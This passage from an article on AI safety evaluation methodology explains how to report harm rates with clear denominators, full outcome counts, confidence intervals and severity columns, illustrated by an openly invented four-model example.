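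4. State how the report will show an undefined rate. "0 of 0" or a blank cell is clearest. If an average has to include undefined cases, the report should give the convention and the number of cases it affects, because the choice can change the average considerably.
5. Show the rate over all cases and the count of every joint outcome, including errors and disputed responses. The counts add up to the full test, so a model can't improve its result by moving failures out of the denominator.
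6. Give absolute changes along with relative ones. A fall from two violations to one is a 50% reduction however many cases the testers examined.
7. Set a minimum number of eligible cases for rankings, and mark statistical ties. The evalstats floor of 15 items is too low for this purpose, since an observed rate of 50% would have an interval of about 23 percentage points on either side. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 93 cases.

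### One results table, before and after

In this invented example, a developer gives 300 harmful requests to each of four models, records one response per request, and publishes the table below. The last column compares each model with its previous version on the same 300 requests.

| Rank | Model | Harm rate | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0% | −100% |
| 2 | D | 20% | +25% |
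| 3 | B | 30% | −20% |
| 4 | A | 50% | −50% |

Model C looks perfect, while Model A looks like the most dangerous of the four. The harm rate covers only the requests that a model answered, but the table doesn't mention this. Under the procedure, the developer would first publish the outcomes:

| Model | Refused | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 292 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 300 |
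| B | 180 | 84 | 36 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 297 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 300 |
| D | 150 | 120 | 30 | 0 | 300 |

The rates are calculated from these counts, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. Before the test, the developer decided to keep errors in the total but not count them as answers, and to require at least 100 answers for ranking models on answered requests.

| Model | Harmful, all requests | Harmful, answered requests | Change in harmful answers |
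|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7% (0.2% to 2.4%) | 2 of 4, 50% (15% to 85%), too few to rank | 4 to 2 (−0.7 points, −50%) |
| B | 12.0% (8.8% to 16.2%) | 36 of 120, 30% (23% to 39%) | 45 to 36 (−3.0 points, −20%) |
| C | 0.0% (0.0% to 1.3%) | 0 of 0, undefined | 1 to 0 (−0.3 points, −100%) |
| D | 10.0% (7.1% to 13.9%) | 30 of 150, 20% (14% to 27%) | 24 to 30 (+2.0 points, +25%) |

Model A moves from last place to a tie for first with Model C, and both are clearly ahead of B and D when measured over all requests. C's 0% in the original table came from software that printed 0/0 as zero. C now has a measured result of 0 of 300, although three errors remain unexplained. If all three had hidden harmful answers, its rate would be 1.0%.

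Models B and D both have enough answers for a comparison on answered requests, and they differ by 10 percentage points. If the responses are independent, the interval for this difference runs from just below zero to about 20 points, so the developer should report a tie, although the data favour D. None of the changes from the previous versions is large enough to rule out chance. Even for B, which gave nine fewer harmful answers, the interval runs from a decrease of 8.5 points to an increase of 2.5.

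The new tables still can't show whether A and C are useful, so the developer also needs counts for harmless requests.

### Rare failures and readers' time

Critics could object that a minimum count will hide the failures that matter most, because serious failures are often rare and a category with only two harmful answers would drop out of the results. Princeton University's comment makes the related point that averages can conceal how severe failures are. It notes that engineers of safety-critical systems may prefer frequent harmless faults to a rare catastrophic one.

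The objection is right about any rule that deletes results, but it is weaker if the minimum applies only to rankings and the counts stay in the table. Model A's two harmful answers prove that the model can produce such answers, regardless of the denominator. If one of them contains working instructions for a weapon, the report should describe it separately, whatever the rate.

Results tables need a separate column for severity. In the Chinese benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate under attack of seven categories (18.3%), but the highest rate of unsafe responses with practical value to a wrongdoer (13.3%). A table with only safe and unsafe counts would have made that category look the least worrying.

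A minimum also lets a developer avoid a bad ranking, for example by including only ten weapons prompts so that the category never qualifies. Requiring enough prompts in each serious category before the test begins would prevent this, but a model that refuses nearly everything may still leave too few *eligible* cases. The ranking should then use the rate over all requests.

The other objection is that full tables are a burden. Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators and policy staff, and all the policy participants said people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. Checklists also burden authors, and evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation.

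Their answer is to keep one full record and show it in two ways, with a plain-language summary by default and technical details for those who want them. For the invented example, the summary could read "Model A gave 2 harmful answers to 300 harmful requests," which is a little longer than "50%" but much harder to misread. The full tables could go in an appendix, and software can generate them from the log of individual results, so authors don't have to fill in another form.

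Whoever writes a summary still has to choose which rate goes in the headline. For most readers it should probably be the rate over all requests, with the conditional rate left to people who study a particular safeguard. There is little evidence on how well readers understand either format. Interviewees were generally positive about the cards as a whole, and one said that having most of the necessary information in one place saved a lot of time, but systematic usability tests have yet to be done.
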